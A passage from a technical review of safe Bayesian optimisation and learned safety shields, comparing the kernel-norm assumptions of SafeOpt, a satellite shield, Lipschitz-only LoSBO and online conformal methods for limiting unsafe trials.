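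This proof doesn't require a stationary kernel. A warped kernel, a Gibbs kernel or a pretrained deep kernel could qualify if it is smooth enough and the engineer fixes it in advance. But the proof still assumes a known norm bound $B$, and Teutsch and colleagues list a wrong kernel and a wrong $B$ as limitations of their method. The finite-library theorem, also from 2026, lets the engineer use the readings to choose the kernel, but its constants are far too large for a safety rule.

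### A shield for a spacecraft

*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (Reed and Lahijanian, 2024) combines the error bounds for bounded noise with the division into regions. A shield filters the actions of another controller, such as one trained by reinforcement learning. It allows any action that passes a safety test and replaces any that fails. Here an action passes if the worst-case probability of eventually breaking the safety rule stays below 5 per cent.

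The first system had two dimensions and bounded noise. For each action, Reed and Lahijanian trained the network on 1,000 readings and used 100 in the posterior. They tested the shield in three environments. In the first two, the agent only had to stay in bounds and avoid any obstacles. In the third, an agent that had got wet also had to stay away from its charging station until it was dry. They simulated 1,000 steps from a million random starting points, and no shielded run broke its rule.

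The second system was an Earth-observing satellite with 35 possible actions. Its model had six inputs, including battery power and the speed of the wheels that turn the satellite. A flight-approved simulator supplied 125,000 readings per action to build the deep kernel, though the paper does not report how many were used to compute the posterior. Building the finite model took 17 hours.

Reed and Lahijanian required the satellite to remain safe for the next two one-minute steps. The shield could guarantee this from 59.6 per cent of the regions, and in another 20.4 per cent it could not guarantee that any action was safe. They then simulated 1,000 satellites choosing actions at random for ten orbits. All failed without the shield, and all survived with it. When they required safety for all time, the method found no safe action anywhere.

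These are impressive results for a learned model in six dimensions, but the formal guarantee still depends on a valid norm bound for the deep kernel. The shield also requires the error bound to hold simultaneously at every point in each region, so the gap that Teutsch and colleagues identified affects it too. The data came from a simulator, where the satellite could fail harmlessly. The approach is therefore better suited to systems that engineers can simulate accurately before deployment than to a search that must learn the boundary on the machine itself.

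### Safety from a limit on the slope

Another option is to make the safety decision without relying on the kernel. Fiedler and colleagues found no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a theoretically valid $\beta$. Tuning a constant $\beta$ by trial and error doesn't solve this, because the tuning trials also have to be safe.

Their alternative is Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). It needs a limit $E$ on the size of the noise and a Lipschitz constant $L$, the cap on the slope that the original SafeOpt also used. After a test at $x_t$ returns $y_t$, the algorithm admits every input $x$ for which

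$$y_t-E-L\,d(x_t,x)\ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the inputs and $h$ the safety threshold. The proof is short: the true value at $x_t$ is at least $y_t-E$, and the function can fall by at most $L\,d(x_t,x)$ on the way to $x$. If both limits are correct, every test is certain to be safe, not just likely to be.

The Gaussian process now only determines which admitted input to test next, so a bad kernel may waste trials but can't cause a violation. An engineer can therefore use a deep kernel, refit it after every trial and set $\beta$ freely.

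Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with SafeOpt on 100 functions with a norm of 10, with 10,000 runs per function. They measured performance as the safety margin of the best setting found, as a share of the largest possible margin.

| Algorithm | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
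| SafeOpt, $B=2.5$ (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B=10$ (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B=20$ (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the correct norm, SafeOpt was safe but failed to start in almost a third of runs. LoSBO was just as safe and performed best. But it had a very good Lipschitz constant, because Fiedler and colleagues computed the steepest slope from the true function and added 10 per cent. They also have no proof that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect it explores poorly in some unusual cases, though they saw none.

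*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests taking the Lipschitz constant, which bounds the safety function's slope, from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Engineers can interpret a maximum slope much more easily than an RKHS norm, but they can't safely estimate it from the search's own readings, because the search already needs the constant to choose safe readings.

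Like a single lengthscale, a single Lipschitz constant is a uniform assumption. It must be at least as large as the steepest slope in the range, and the algorithm then allows for that slope everywhere. Suppose the safety function is level at 1 up to 0.25 and then falls to $-1$ over a width of 0.01. The constant must be at least 200, so with a threshold of 0 and no noise, a reading of 1 extends the safe set by only 0.005. Extending it from 0.20 down to 0 takes 40 tests, even though the function is flat there. This is fewer than the 88 tests that the exponential kernel needed with a valid norm bound, but still more than is practical in many hardware searches. If the drop is a true jump, no finite constant is valid.

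The proof also works if the maximum fall is some other increasing function of distance, but that function has to be the same everywhere. A slope limit that varied with location would help much more. If the engineer knew that the slope was at most 5 up to 0.24 and at most 200 beyond it, a single reading at 0.20 would certify everything from 0 to 0.244. But the engineer would have to know roughly where the drop was, as with a Gibbs kernel.

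### Controlling the violation rate

Online conformal prediction gives up the aim of preventing every violation and makes almost no assumptions about the function. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, the engineer sets the largest acceptable share of unsafe trials, $\alpha$. The algorithm keeps a running tally $\Delta_t$, which it updates after every test:

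$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\,(e_t-a).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the test was unsafe and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $a$ is the target rate adjusted for the number of trials. The next $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations at which a Gaussian interval has coverage $\Delta_{t+1}$. If $\Delta_{t+1}$ reaches 1, $\beta$ becomes infinite and the algorithm may test only the seed inputs, which are known to be safe.

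Because the seed inputs stop the tally from growing, the share of unsafe trials over the whole search stays at or below the target. With noise-free safety readings, this holds for any safety function, even one with a jump, and for any kernel, however badly fitted. A version for noisy readings meets the target with a chosen probability.

The guarantee limits the number of violations but not their severity. In a search of 30 trials, a target of 10 per cent permits three crashes, however severe.

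The algorithm also becomes more cautious only after a violation, and safe tests make it less cautious. Suppose the target is 20 per cent over 30 trials, $\eta$ is 1, and $\beta$ starts at 1.96. Six safe tests in a row reduce $\beta$ to zero, and the rule then admits every input whose posterior mean reaches the threshold. A search that has collected readings only from flat regions could therefore reach a steep boundary with no safety margin.
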